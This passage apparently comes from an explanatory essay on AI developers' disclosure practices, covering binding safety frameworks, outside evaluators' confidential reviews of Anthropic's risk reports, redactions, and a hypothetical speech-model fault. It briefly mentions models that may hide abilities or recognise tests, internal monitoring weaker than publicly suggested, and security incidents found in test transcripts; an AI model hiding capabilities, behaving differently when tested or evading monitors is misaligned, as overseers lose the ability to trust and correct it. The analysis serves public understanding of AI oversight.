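A binding duty can also encourage a company to promise less, because a court can enforce its promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Mowshowitz reports that Calvin accused Anthropic of creating a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its voluntary policy and has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Readers should therefore check which of two similar documents is legally binding before they rely on the more generous one.

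### What an outside evaluator could read

A company can also show sensitive details to someone who agrees not to publish them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model acting on goals its developers did not intend. The public version has redactions, but staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the internal version.

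In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Although the public report was long and detailed, someone who read only that version would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

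The public report admits uncertainty. Its limitations section has headings warning that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Any company that trains advanced models could give the same warnings. The report leaves out examples of Anthropic's own monitoring falling short, which would be specific to the company. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since describing what a monitoring system misses could help someone evade it, but the effect on the public's view of the monitoring is the same whatever the reason.

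Another part of the report shows how an accurate number can lack candour. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was correct on that estimate, but it omitted how close the figure was to two and how unsure the company was.

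That uncertainty affected the outside reviewers' conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

### Verdicts without the evidence

When a developer shares evidence confidentially with an outside evaluator, the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the developer. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that rival developers could have used the confidential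 details to move faster. The public therefore has to take METR's word for much of the assessment.

METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's own findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers at least know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns, as they would if a model card field were marked "not tested" instead of left blank.

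Redaction varied greatly by subject. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review of misalignment or cut any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues criticised the company's evidence and monitoring in that review, but Anthropic cut nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. A few weeks later, Anthropic heavily redacted the assessment of research speed. In these two cases, it seems to have worried more about helping rivals than about embarrassment. The comparison is imperfect, because the October review relied only on the internal report, and the reviewers knew about the veto while they were writing.

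An earlier exercise, the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), involved more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the report assessed risks from AI agents working inside them. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

An evaluator who reads the private version can also improve the public one by challenging its claims, which doesn't happen when an author fills in a template alone. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. They thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, however, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026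 risk report did not adequately support its claim of low risk, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text in response.

Preparing material for an outside reader can turn up facts that the company didn't know and lead it to disclose more. Anthropic disclosed three of its security incidents in July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling files to share with METR, and identified a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Because Anthropic had already admitted to three incidents, disclosing a fourth may have hurt it less than disclosing a first would have.

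All of this evidence comes from companies that agreed to be evaluated, and most of it comes from one company. Companies with more to hide may be less willing to agree. An evaluator who needs a company's permission also has a reason to be polite, although METR's criticisms of Anthropic suggest that METR can be critical anyway.

The speech team could choose among similar readers.

| Who learns about the Glaswegian accents | What the team risks | What the reader can do |
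|---|---|---|
| The public | Lost customers, lawsuits and bad publicity | Choose another model or check the claim |
| One hospital, under a confidentiality agreement | Losing that sale | Test the model on its own patients or ask for a fix |
| An evaluator the team has invited | A critical published verdict | Ask questions and describe the problem in general terms |
| A regulator | A fine or an order to change the product | Demand the test records and compare several companies |

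Confidentiality reduces the risk from rivals and journalists, but it doesn't always make it easier to be candid. A company may fear one regulator more than a thousand readers who can't fine it. A hospital is probably the easiest reader to be frank with, like the city whose vendor felt safe enough in their relationship to give it an imperfect answer.

Confidential disclosure also leaves some users uninformed. If the team tells the regulator about the fault with accents and the regulator does nothing, a doctor in Glasgow will go on trusting the transcripts. An agreement with one hospital has the same problem, because another hospital across the city may buy the model the following week without hearing about the fault.
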